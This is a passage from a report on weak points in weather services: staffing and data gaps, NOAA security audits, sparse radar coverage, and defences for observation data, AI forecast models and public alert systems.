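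Some offices also stopped launching weather balloons on schedule. Weather services around the world release balloons at the same times each day to give forecast models a consistent picture of the atmosphere. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired from NOAA in 2025, published a map from 29 October 2026 that showed morning data missing from large areas between the Plains and the west coast. Gerard (2026) reported in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* that the data returned on 1 November, after the National Weather Service ordered its sites back to the standard times. Alaska has had gaps for longer, and as far as he knows they continue. These gaps also affect forecasts further south and east, because Alaska's weather moves over the rest of North America.

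It is unclear how much the missing balloons harmed forecasts. Gerard found that the service's global model was less accurate in 2025 than in 2024, but the weather is harder to predict in some years than in others. The agency told Harvey that it saw no overall decline due to the balloon schedule. It could test this by rerunning its model on archived data with and without the balloon measurements, but as of June it had made no detailed study. Gerard calls the evidence on models mixed, but he is more certain that the gaps damaged forecasters' confidence in their data. Forecasters who routinely distrust their data are less likely to notice when someone has falsified them.

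The link between staffing and missed warnings is also unclear. Tornadoes struck central Kansas on 13 April 2026 after the National Weather Service had predicted almost no chance of them, but nobody has shown that vacancies or missing data caused the error. Commerce OIG's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) examined staffing, forecasts and alerts during the Texas flood of July 2025. Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026) reports that one community received a timely warning while another just downstream had dangerously little notice. The OIG review also confirmed significant vacancies, though staff said these had not affected their response.

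Whether an agency has a spare when equipment fails depends on its funding. In August 2023, as Hurricane Idalia threatened Florida, maintenance problems grounded all three of NOAA's hurricane aircraft at once. The only reliable backup for NOAA's geostationary weather satellites reaches the end of its design life by 2032, and Commerce OIG does not expect the first next-generation satellite to be working until 2033. NOAA's recent overhaul of the 159 weather radars left out more than 4,000 components that are becoming obsolete or hard to buy.

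The White House asked Congress to cut NOAA's budget for 2027 by about 26%, to $4.54 billion. A House committee approved a bill that would cut it by about 1%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*. A temporary law keeps spending at the 2026 rate until 11 December. An agency has trouble committing to a replacement that takes years to build when it does not know what its budget will be.

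### What the security reviews tested

Commerce OIG's *National Weather Service Should Further Strengthen Its Protection of Essential Operational Technology* (2025) describes the most detailed public test of the weather service's own defences. Operational technology is equipment that senses or controls something physical, such as the service's buoys and radars. The auditors checked how the service had set up four systems, which they called A to D to avoid identifying them, and staged a mock intrusion into System B from inside the network.

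The outer defences were strong, and System A, the most valuable, was well protected. The other three had weaknesses that would help an intruder who had already got inside:

- On System B, the auditors found readable passwords and a device that still had its factory-set username and password. The device stayed vulnerable for about six months. The service's inventory also missed some devices, including one whose manufacturer no longer supplied security updates.
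- The service had put test websites for System C's replacement on the public internet, with login details that an attacker could have guessed.
- About 90% of System D's devices did not receive the required weekly scan for known flaws. They are spread across the country, several offices shared the job, and no central tool existed.

The 2025 staff losses cannot have caused these weaknesses, because the auditors did most of their work in 2024. The review attributes the weaknesses to wrong settings, incomplete inventories and work divided between offices, not to a lack of staff. Extra people would not necessarily have fixed these problems, but repairs also require staff. The service planned to centralise System D's scanning by June 2025, and the recommendation was still open nine months later.

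Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists the recommendations that the department and its agencies had not carried out by 31 March 2026. The table combines this report with Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) and a summary, reposted by Right Now Oregon (2024), of an audit of NOAA's satellite data system.

| Review | What the auditors examined | Recommendations still open |
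|---|---|---|
| Weather service equipment, February 2025 | Passwords, encryption and scanning on four systems | 2 of 4: encrypt internal traffic; scan every device |
| Flaws reported by the public, November 2025 | Whether the department repairs flaws that outsiders find in its public systems | 2 of 3: update procedures; automate reminders about late repairs |
| NOAA's cloud system for satellite data, August 2024 | Project management, security testing and choice of cloud platform | None listed |
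| Logins to the department's most important systems, January 2024 | Use of a second proof of identity besides a password | 1 of 8 |
| Flaws in the most important systems, September 2023 | Whether the department finds and repairs them | 1 of 4 |

Auditors concluded that NOAA had inadequately tested the security of its satellite data system and built the system on a cloud platform that could not meet its security needs. No recommendations remain open, which suggests that NOAA has since acted but does not show how well the changes work. An older audit, reported by MeriTalk, found that NOAA kept its directories of user accounts on operating systems that no longer received updates. The weather service's directory was among those examined.

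There is little evidence about security staff specifically. The equipment review gives no figure for the people who look after the four systems, and there appears to be no public count for the weather service. The closest available figure is for the department's central technology office, which was 35% short of staff in 2025. Commerce OIG rated the whole department's security at level 2 of 5 for identifying, preventing, detecting and responding to attacks, and level 3 for recovering from them, all below level 4, which counts as effective. The department did no better in 2024 than in 2023, so the weakness also predates the cuts.

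The federal government has trouble counting cybersecurity staff across its agencies. It launched a dashboard of this workforce in 2023, but GAO found that the office that runs it and five of six other agencies no longer use it, according to FedScoop. GAO does not appear to have published a recent security review of NOAA.

### Countries with few instruments

Africa has 37 weather radars, while Europe and the United States together have 636, according to Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2025) in *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*. They describe the two regions as similar in population and land area, but Africa's land area is about 50% larger, so the comparison if anything understates the gap.

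Suppose that each radar gives useful data out to 200 km, and so covers about 126,000 square kilometres.

| | Africa | Europe and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land area | 30 million km² | 20 million km² |
| Radars | 37 | 636 |
| Combined coverage if no circles overlapped | 4.6 million km² | 80 million km² |
| Coverage as a share of the land | 15% | 400% |

If radars were spaced perfectly, an average place in Europe and the United States would be within range of four, so a neighbouring radar can often cover for a broken one or reveal a false reading. Africa's radars would still leave 85% of the land uncovered, and if one failed, there would usually be no other to replace it. Real coverage is less even because mountains block the beam and weather services put radars near cities.

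Tiggeloven and colleagues report that more than half of existing stations provide data too inaccurate for reliable forecasting. A badly calibrated radar can also make an intruder's tampering harder to notice, because staff who are used to wrong readings have little reason to investigate another. Half of the world's countries have no early warning system, and the largest gaps are in the Global South and in rural areas.

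Research on AI for disaster warnings does not yet make up for shortages of staff and money. Tiggeloven and colleagues reviewed 324 papers and found comparatively few case studies in Africa and South America. About 79% of the case studies were research only, and the rest were prototypes or working systems. Only 6% of the papers dealt with delivering warnings and 1% with preparing people to respond, although both depend heavily on local staff.

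A service that cannot keep its radars calibrated is unlikely to employ someone to watch its network for intruders, though this is inferred from the state of its equipment rather than from data on security staff. But a small service may also have fewer connected devices for an attacker to reach.

### Software that small teams maintain

Forecasters in rich and poor countries depend on free software that small groups maintain, often on short grants. The US programme Unidata, for example, maintains netCDF, a file format and code library that climate researchers use worldwide. In May 2025 Unidata paused most of its work and sent most of its staff home because its next federal funding had not arrived. Existing copies of netCDF kept working, but few people would have been available to fix a serious flaw found during the pause.

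Attackers can also take advantage of an exhausted maintainer. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux computers. Most climate models run on Linux. One volunteer had maintained the program largely alone. Someone whose real identity is still unknown had offered him help for about two years, gaining his trust and eventually the right to publish new versions. The engineer found the backdoor because logins were taking half a second too long. It had not yet spread beyond a few test versions of Linux. The case had nothing to do with weather, but the same approach could work on any small project with too few maintainers.

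Accidental faults also last longer when staff and money are short. Volunteers found the missing friction in the ICON model within days, but only once a hackathon gave them time to look.

### Whether AI eases the shortage

AI makes forecasts faster and more affordable, as an official of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, said in WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026). This frees money only if a service replaces its old model. If the physics-based model costs 100 units a year to run, replacing it with an AI model as cheap to run as NOAA's cuts the bill to 0.3, but running both raises it to 100.3. The large services described earlier run both, so they have gained better forecasts for a small extra cost, but no spare budget for technicians or security.

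A country that never had a supercomputer gains much more. Its weather service can run a global AI model on a single graphics processor, which would have been impossible with a physics-based model. AI removes the largest computing cost, but the shortages of instruments and staff remain. The service still needs an assimilated state from a centre such as ECMWF, local observations to compare with the forecast, someone who knows the region well enough to question it, and security updates for the computer.

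AI could also do some of the staff's work. Commerce OIG suggests that it might offset part of the department's shortage of security staff, but advises caution because the risks are still emerging. The weather service already uses AI from a commercial supplier to translate its warnings. When that contract expired in March 2025, translation stopped until the two sides signed a new one, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The lapse involved no attack or software fault. The service had spent about $2.7 million on the project over four years, so some people had depended entirely on a fairly small contract for warnings in their own language.

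Relying on one supplier is not always worse than running many separate systems. Suppose 100 counties could either each run their own alert system, with each system failing independently on 1% of days, or all use one company with better engineers, whose platform fails on 0.1% of days.

| | 100 separate systems | One shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Days without alerts per county per year | 3.65 | 0.37 |
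| Chance that at least ten counties fail on a given day | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The shared platform is ten times as reliable for each county, but when it fails, no county can send alerts for its neighbours. Like CodeRED, it is a more attractive target than any one county's system. The shared platform is the better choice only if its better security outweighs the extra attention from attackers.

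Forecasting is also coming to depend on a few suppliers, chiefly ECMWF and large technology companies, which make the leading AI models. The supplier failures documented so far involve alert platforms and translation, not forecast models. A small service would be less exposed if it had downloaded an open model such as AIFS, because it could keep running the model after the developer stopped supporting it, as long as some centre still supplied the assimilated state. A service that only buys finished forecasts through a company's cloud loses them as soon as the company raises the price beyond the service's budget, withdraws the product or goes offline.

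## Defences for data, models and warning services

An understaffed weather service cannot adopt every defence that researchers propose, so it helps to know which ones would have stopped past failures. Many of the useful defences are old ones that weather services built to catch broken instruments and bad forecasts, and they also catch some tampering. Defences designed to counter attacks on AI weather models exist mostly in research papers.

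### Watching the instruments

A simple way to protect temperature readings is to install more than one thermometer. NOAA's Climate Reference Network, which tracks long-term climate change in the United States, has three at each station, each in its own ventilated housing, and software compares their readings. If one shows 21.9 °C and the others show 16.9 °C, the software can discard the higher reading. NOAA chose this design to catch failing sensors, but it would also make the kind of interference suspected in Paris harder, because a person would have to heat at least two thermometers by the same amount. Someone could still warm the air around all three. Fences and cameras might prevent that, though few services could afford them at every remote station.

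Operators can check a station's readings against its neighbours' without new equipment. Suppose five stations around an airport read 16.4, 16.7, 16.9, 17.0 and 17.3 °C, and the airport normally stays within 1 °C of their median. An airport reading of 21.9 °C is 5 °C above the median and warrants checking. The median is safer than the average here because one false reading affects it less. If someone had also heated the warmest neighbour's sensor to 22 °C, the average would rise from 16.9 to 17.8 °C, but the median would stay the same.

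The Paris spikes would have failed this check. Hallali described them to DL News as "a sharp, isolated jump at a single station". But the comparison only helps if it is made before someone acts on the reading. A betting site or an insurer could wait a day for a checked record with almost no disadvantage, but forecasters cannot wait that long. The check also offers no protection if someone alters the readings from neighbouring stations together.

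### Proving where data came from

Weather services are moving their data exchange to WIS2, a new system that WMO put into operation on 1 January 2025, according to its *WIS2 Overview*. Each service publishes observations on its own server and sends a short notice that they are available. Relays called Global Brokers pass the notices on, and Global Caches store copies of the most important data for at least 24 hours. WMO's manual for the system requires several brokers and caches. A broker must also hold back any malformed notice that would disrupt the system and alert the centre that sent it.

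With this duplication, a forecasting centre that subscribes to two brokers, as WMO's guide advises, still receives its notices if one broker fails. The duplication does not protect against a value that is false at the source, because every cache copies it. The guide's simplest procedure is to accept whichever notice arrives first and download the data from the cache it names. A centre that does this would not notice if that cache had altered a file, but comparing copies from two caches would reveal the alteration.

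A WIS2 notice has a field for checking integrity, as in the Swedish example reproduced in *Running a Global Broker* (Giraud et al.). Checks of this kind normally use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a different code, so the recipient can recalculate the code and compare it with the one in the notice. An attacker who can replace both the file and the notice can also replace the code. A digital signature is harder to bypass. The sender combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file.

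WMO's advice has concentrated on protecting the connection. Its training slides, *WIS2 Node implementation*, recommend encryption, read-only access for outsiders and a firewall. During the trial phase, its *Technical Specifications for WIS 2 Nodes for the WIS 2 pilot-phase* "strongly encouraged" national centres to encrypt their data server's connections, while its *Technical Specifications for WIS 2 Global Infrastructure Nodes* required encryption between brokers and caches. Encryption stops someone from altering data between two computers, but it leaves no lasting proof of where the data came from. Parts of aviation go further. In SWIM Registry, a catalogue of European aviation data services, some entries mention digital signatures and others require every user to present a certificate.

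Signatures would have exposed the changes that gamblers in St. Louis made to temperature reports on their way to newspapers, but not a heated thermometer, because the station would have signed the false reading. They may be most useful for protecting archives. A developer who downloads ERA5 from another organization could check the files against a signed list of hashes and find any altered file within minutes. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners recommended hashes, signatures and records of origin for all data that organizations use to train or run AI.

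### Leaving out doubtful suppliers

For uses such as military or space operations, Imgrund and colleagues propose a stricter rule: admit only observations from trusted and carefully validated sources. They accept that this might make forecasts less accurate, and that an attacker could still compromise a trusted source without its owner noticing.

A simple case shows the size of the loss. When independent measurements supplement a short forecast, the typical error of the best estimate is:

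typical error = √( 1 / (1/F + n/O) )

As before, F and O are the error variances of the short forecast and of each measurement, and n is the number of measurements. If F is 1 and O is 2, ten measurements give a typical error of 0.41 °C. Dropping three of them raises the error by 15%, to 0.47 °C, every day, even when no one is tampering. Over an ocean where those three were the only measurements, the error would rise from 0.63 to 1 °C.

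Forecasters have already had to argue about the trade-off between security and access to data. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced that within days it would stop sharing data from its ageing weather satellites. It cited a cybersecurity risk to the computers that processed the data, though nobody had suggested that the data were false. Hurricane specialists objected because the satellites' microwave images show a storm's structure beneath its clouds, even at night. The department postponed the cut-off by a month and then agreed to continue sharing the data.

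A less drastic option is to keep the data but test how much a forecast depends on them. A service could run the assimilation again without one supplier's satellites. If a predicted storm then disappeared from the forecast, forecasters would know which readings to examine first. Weather centres already run such tests on archived data to measure the value of each instrument. Repeating the AI forecast takes little computing, but repeating the assimilation takes much more, so a centre would probably reserve the test for forecasts with serious consequences. No service is known to use the test routinely as a security check.

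### Training models to resist altered inputs

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself less sensitive. For each training example, a program first looks for the small input change that would do the most harm to the current model. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on that altered example, and starts again with the next one. In short:

choose the parameters that minimize the average of (the largest error that any permitted input change can cause)

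No published global AI weather model appears to have had this training. The closest measurements come from wind power forecasts. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) tested one model that predicts Germany's total output from weather maps and another that predicts a single wind farm's output. The attacker could change the input wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of installed capacity.

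| Model | Training | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Germany, from maps | Ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| All of Germany, from maps | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Single wind farm | Ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single wind farm | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

Adversarial training made the map model much more accurate under attack but raised its everyday error by almost a fifth. If we simply average these figures, the training lowers the model's overall error only if an attacker alters more than about 2.5% of its forecasts. For the single farm, the attacker would have to alter more than half. A grid operator might still accept the higher everyday error, because one error of 46% can do more damage than many errors of 6%. Less accurate everyday forecasts are much harder to justify for a public weather service that has never seen such an attack.

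Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the map model was so easy to mislead because it has far more inputs. Each map has 8,500 points, while an attacker of the single-farm model can change only a short series of wind speeds. This fits the earlier calculation in which many tiny changes add up, and it suggests that a global weather model, with millions of inputs, would need the protection more. Such a model would also be harder to train with this protection. The wind-power attack recalculated its changes 100 times for each example. ECMWF adjusted AIFS 260,000 times in the main part of its training, so the same procedure would add 26 million gradient calculations. Developers could use fewer steps, but this would weaken the protection. Imgrund and colleagues expect the training to require too much computation or reduce accuracy too much.

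Protection against one attack may also fail against another. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) studies road traffic, where an attacker can make false sensor readings resemble a real traffic jam. Adversarial training on ordinary small changes barely reduced the damage from these realistic attacks. A separate detector, trained to recognize physically suspicious readings, worked better when the forecasting model received its output as an extra input. This combination beat training on the realistic attack in 13 of 15 comparisons, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal days. The idea seems worth trying in weather forecasting, where a detector could use well-known physical relationships, such as the one between wind and pressure.

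Weather models are also difficult to defend because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences can grow into large ones. A model that had learned to ignore every small difference in its input would resist attackers but also fail to warn of some real hazards. Developers would need to remove only the sensitivities that do not exist in nature, and nobody has shown how to distinguish these reliably from the ones that do.

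### Testing before release

Imgrund and colleagues recommend a more modest step: testing new models against attacks like theirs before release. They also told GenCast's developers about their findings, hoping to work together on countermeasures. Most published robustness tests use random noise instead. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026), researchers added strong noise to the starting states of six AI models. Aurora and SFNO removed much of it and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic patterns, and the noise severely disturbed the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast. These results help in judging the effect of a faulty input but, as explained earlier, are poor evidence about an attack.

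A security test also needs a suitable score. Heinrich and colleagues use two, each between 0 and 1. The score for accuracy is:

score = exp( 1 − error under attack / error without attack )

One score is 1 if an attack does not change the forecast error and 0.37 if the attack doubles it. The other score falls as the forecast moves closer to what the attacker wanted. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low score on either one keeps the result low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

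Testers have to measure the error at the attacker's target. In the traffic study, realistic false readings made the error on the chosen road several times larger, while the average error across the network hardly changed. A worldwide average error would hide a false storm over one city in the same way.

Passing a test shows only that the tested attacks failed. Arif and colleagues therefore point to verification, which calculates a guaranteed limit on how much any permitted input change can change the output. Suppose one step of a model computes 2a − b, and an attacker can change a and b by up to 0.1 each. The result can then change by at most 0.3. If each of ten steps triples the possible change, the guaranteed limit after the tenth is about 5,900, which is far too loose to be useful for a temperature. Better methods give tighter limits, but Imgrund and colleagues note that no weather model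 has such a guarantee yet.

### Protecting model files, and whether to publish them

Hashes and signatures work for model files as well as for data. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing AI models. Services should also prefer file formats that store only numbers, because files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened.

A digital signature would not have stopped the backdoor in XZ Utils, because the attacker had earned the right to publish official releases. Comparing the release with the project's public source code could have revealed the backdoor, since part of the malicious code was only in the release. Small projects lack people with time to make such comparisons.

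Services would reduce the danger by keeping their models secret, and Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that this would greatly hinder their attack. But secrecy would also have prevented their study, as well as the experiments by Sun and colleagues on missing storms and by Pantiukhin and colleagues on repairing emulators. It also does not protect against faults or an employee who copies the parameters.

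The evidence so far favours open access to models. Outsiders with access have found weaknesses several times, while no attacker is known to have used a published weather model to falsify an operational forecast. That could change if services begin to forecast directly from raw observations. A possible compromise is to publish older versions and give only vetted researchers access to the current one. This would offer limited protection if attacks computed on an older version also worked on the current one.

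### Comparing AI forecasts with physics-based ones

A service could use a fast AI model for everyday forecasts and run a physics-based model only when the AI predicts something extreme. Imgrund and colleagues call this selective verification and reject it as insufficient, for the reasons given in the table.

| What the attacker does | What the AI model predicts | Does an extreme forecast trigger a check? | Could a permanent comparison notice? |
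|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a storm | A storm | Yes | Yes |
| Moves a storm along the coast | A storm in the wrong place | Yes | Yes |
| Hides a storm | Ordinary weather | No | Yes |

A storm hidden from the forecast never triggers the check, because the forecast looks ordinary. The rule therefore fails when a missed warning could lead to the most deaths.

Running both models all the time avoids this problem, and the large weather services already do so, mainly for accuracy. Both forecasts must then count, so that forecasters investigate when either model shows a storm that the other lacks. A service that cannot afford a physics-based model can compare its AI forecast with one that another centre publishes. Failing that, it could check at random. If it checked one forecast in ten, and an attacker had to keep a hurricane hidden through eight updates, the chance of at least one check in that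 time would be:

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

Comparing AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based model is not an independent check on the input data, because both models start from the same atmospheric state. A forecast from a centre that runs its own data assimilation is a better check, although a falsified satellite reading may have reached that centre too.

Disagreement is also a poor sign of an attack, because models often disagree when neither has been attacked. Suppose an attacker alters one forecast in 10,000 and every attack makes the models disagree sharply, but they also disagree sharply in 2% of ordinary forecasts. Then only about one sharp disagreement in 200 comes from an attack. A service also should not automatically assume that the physics-based model is right, since the AI model's early track for Hurricane Isaias was the better one. Imgrund and colleagues make the same point, and conclude that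 running both types side by side is not an adequate long-term defence.

Comparing an AI forecast with one from a physics-based model seems useful for prompting a closer look. It would have flagged the false rain in the early AIFS forecasts, since a physics-based model would have had no basis for predicting rain where skies were clear. The comparison doesn't show which forecast is wrong, so a person has to go back to the observations.

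### Review by forecasters

A chief forecaster at Météo-France's 24-hour forecasting centre in Toulouse issues the national map of weather warnings each afternoon (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *À Météo-France, des équipes mobilisées "H24" pour préparer prévisions et vigilances*, 2026). The WMO wants national services like Météo-France to remain the authoritative source of warnings as AI spreads, partly so that the public knows whom to trust when forecasts conflict.

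Forecasters would probably notice a crude attack, but nobody has tested whether they can recognize a carefully altered forecast. Researchers could test this inexpensively by mixing altered and genuine forecasts and asking forecasters on an ordinary shift to pick out the false ones.

Staff may also be present without checking the output, as happened with the map that included invented towns in Idaho. Review works best when it is assigned to a named person who has time set aside for it.

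The time a person takes to approve a warning matters more for some hazards than for others. A ten-minute delay makes almost no difference to a hurricane forecast issued three days ahead. An earthquake's damaging waves travel about 3.5 kilometres per second, so they would spread another 70 kilometres while a person took 20 seconds to approve an alert, and everyone in that area would feel the shaking before the warning arrived. Earthquake systems therefore have to build their safeguards into the software. A person could only cancel the false alert in Nevada after it had gone out. Tornadoes and flash floods allow more time than earthquakes but less than hurricanes, and a service may reasonably let one forecaster issue those warnings alone.

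### Making sure an alert is genuine

Attackers have hijacked alert channels far more often than they are known to have tampered with forecasts, and the remedies are well established. In the United States, the federal alert gateway, IPAWS, rejects any alert that lacks a valid signature made with the sender's digital certificate. FEMA can also block individual senders without closing the gateway to everyone else, as it did after the CodeRED break-in.

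Authentication would have prevented the false alarm in Dallas in 2017, when someone set off the city's sirens by radio. The city added encryption afterwards. Changing the factory-set passwords on the stations' alert equipment would have been enough to prevent the 2013 zombie broadcasts.

Protection for warning messages often stops before they reach the public. Phones in the United States accept emergency alerts from any mobile mast that appears to belong to their network, without checking the issuing authority's signature. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed in controlled experiments that a fake mast could send false presidential alerts. They estimated that four small transmitters could reach about 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium. There is no known case of anyone using this method to fake a weather warning. Fixing the weakness would require changes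 by phone makers and networks around the world.

A genuine signature also does not show that a message is true. During a drill on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a live alert about an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. The state then required two people to approve each alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance. Preparing such a message costs almost nothing, and any warning service could do it.

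### Backup channels and practice

ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a technical report on AI in disaster communication, advises warning services to use several channels in parallel, with regular maintenance and backup systems. The channels include phone messages, social media, radio, television, flags and volunteers who go door to door. None of the AI projects in the report shows how AI could help deliver warnings or guide people's response.

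If phone messages reach 80% of residents and sirens reach 60%, independently of each other, together they reach:

1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 92%

If two warning channels depend on the same company's platform and it fails, neither reaches anyone. In the CodeRED and Everbridge outages, an authority's ability to send alerts depended largely on whether it had another route to the federal gateway. A warning service should therefore count its suppliers, power sources and networks as well as its channels. Each extra channel also needs its own passwords and updates, and an unguarded one gives attackers another way to send a false alarm.

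Backup plans are unreliable until people practise them. Germany held its first nationwide warning day since reunification in September 2020. So many authorities sent alerts at once that the central system could not cope, and some app notifications arrived about half an hour late. The exercise revealed this problem on a day without a disaster, and Germany later introduced cell broadcast, which sends a warning to all phones near a mast. In the United States, FEMA asks alerting authorities to show every month, in a test environment, that they can write and send a message. This keeps staff familiar with the normal route, but only a drill with the main platform switched off would show whether they could warn a town after that route had failed.

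### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

Only a few of these defences are legally required for weather services. The table lists the main documents. WIS2 is the WMO data exchange described above, NIST is the US standards institute, and CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Document | Date | Is it binding? | Does it cover weather services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | Yes, through national law | Not by name, but often as public bodies |
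| EU's AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Yes | Forecasting is not on its list of high-risk uses |
| WMO's manual for WIS2 | Approved in 2023 | On WMO members, without penalties | Yes |
| WMO's guide to IT security | 2013 | No | Yes |
| ITU's report on disaster communication | September 2025 | No | Yes, and other warning services |
| NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning | Latest edition March 2025 | No | Useful to anyone who runs AI |
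| Guidance from CISA and partners on AI in operational technology | December 2025 | No | Useful for equipment such as radars and sirens |

NIS2 is the most practical European law for this purpose. It requires organizations to manage risks, keep backups and examine their suppliers' security. They must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. In 2014, US officials publicly described the effects of the break-in at NOAA as maintenance. NIS2 would have required them to inform the responsible authority quickly, though not necessarily to tell the public more.

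The directive covers central government bodies, as each country defines them, and some operators of satellite ground stations, so national law determines whether it covers a particular weather service. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that they still had not fully adopted the directive, and Germany's law took effect only that December. The German law imposes duties on federal authorities, so it should cover Deutscher Wetterdienst.

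The AI Act deals more directly with the subject but applies less often. Developers of high-risk AI systems must protect them against data poisoning and adversarial inputs, and make human oversight possible. The law's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in electricity or water supply, and AI that sets priorities for sending emergency crews. The list does not include weather forecasting or public warnings as such, and the law exempts systems built solely for research. These duties therefore don't seem to cover an ordinary AI forecast, but they could cover a program that uses the forecast to decide where fire engines go.

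Those duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay makes little difference to most weather services, but anyone building a dispatch system should check the date in the current text of the law.

In the United States, the strongest duties come from an older law on federal information security, which applies to NOAA. Auditors gave NOAA's parent department low ratings for its progress under that law. Federal systems must also follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, but NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning only provides common terms. It distinguishes evasion, which alters the input to a finished model, as in the attack on GenCast, from data poisoning and attacks that extract private information.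 Heating a thermometer whose reading decides a bet fits none of these categories because no model is involved, so a service that planned its defences only from this list would overlook it.

In joint guidance, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Germany and other countries advise operators to understand how AI can fail, use it only where the benefit justifies the risk, test and monitor it, keep people responsible for safety, and have a way to continue if the AI stops working. This is sensible advice for a flood gate or a siren network, but it applies only by analogy to a weather model on a supercomputer, which is not operational technology.

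WMO's rules apply to more weather services than any of these laws, but WMO cannot fine anyone. Its members promise to do their utmost to follow its technical standards and to explain when they cannot. Under the WIS2 manual, the evaluation of a new centre must check whether its data meet the requirements for security, authenticity and reliability. WMO's *Guide to Information Technology Security* (2013) predates AI weather models by years. WMO is now helping to develop international standards for AI in weather and disaster warning through an ITU-led initiative.

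Sharing news of an attack is one of the weakest points. WMO's *WIS IT Security Incident Management Process* (2018) noted that the 2013 guide did not explain how to manage an incident. According to WMO's *Part VI. Information Management*, centres "should" take part in a common response process as far as national rules permit. An undated WMO draft explains this condition by noting that many weather services belong to governments, and some would probably need high-level permission before telling foreign partners about a break-in. Forecasting centres use one another's observations within hours, so false readings from a country's stations could already be in other centres' forecasts before its government gave permission.
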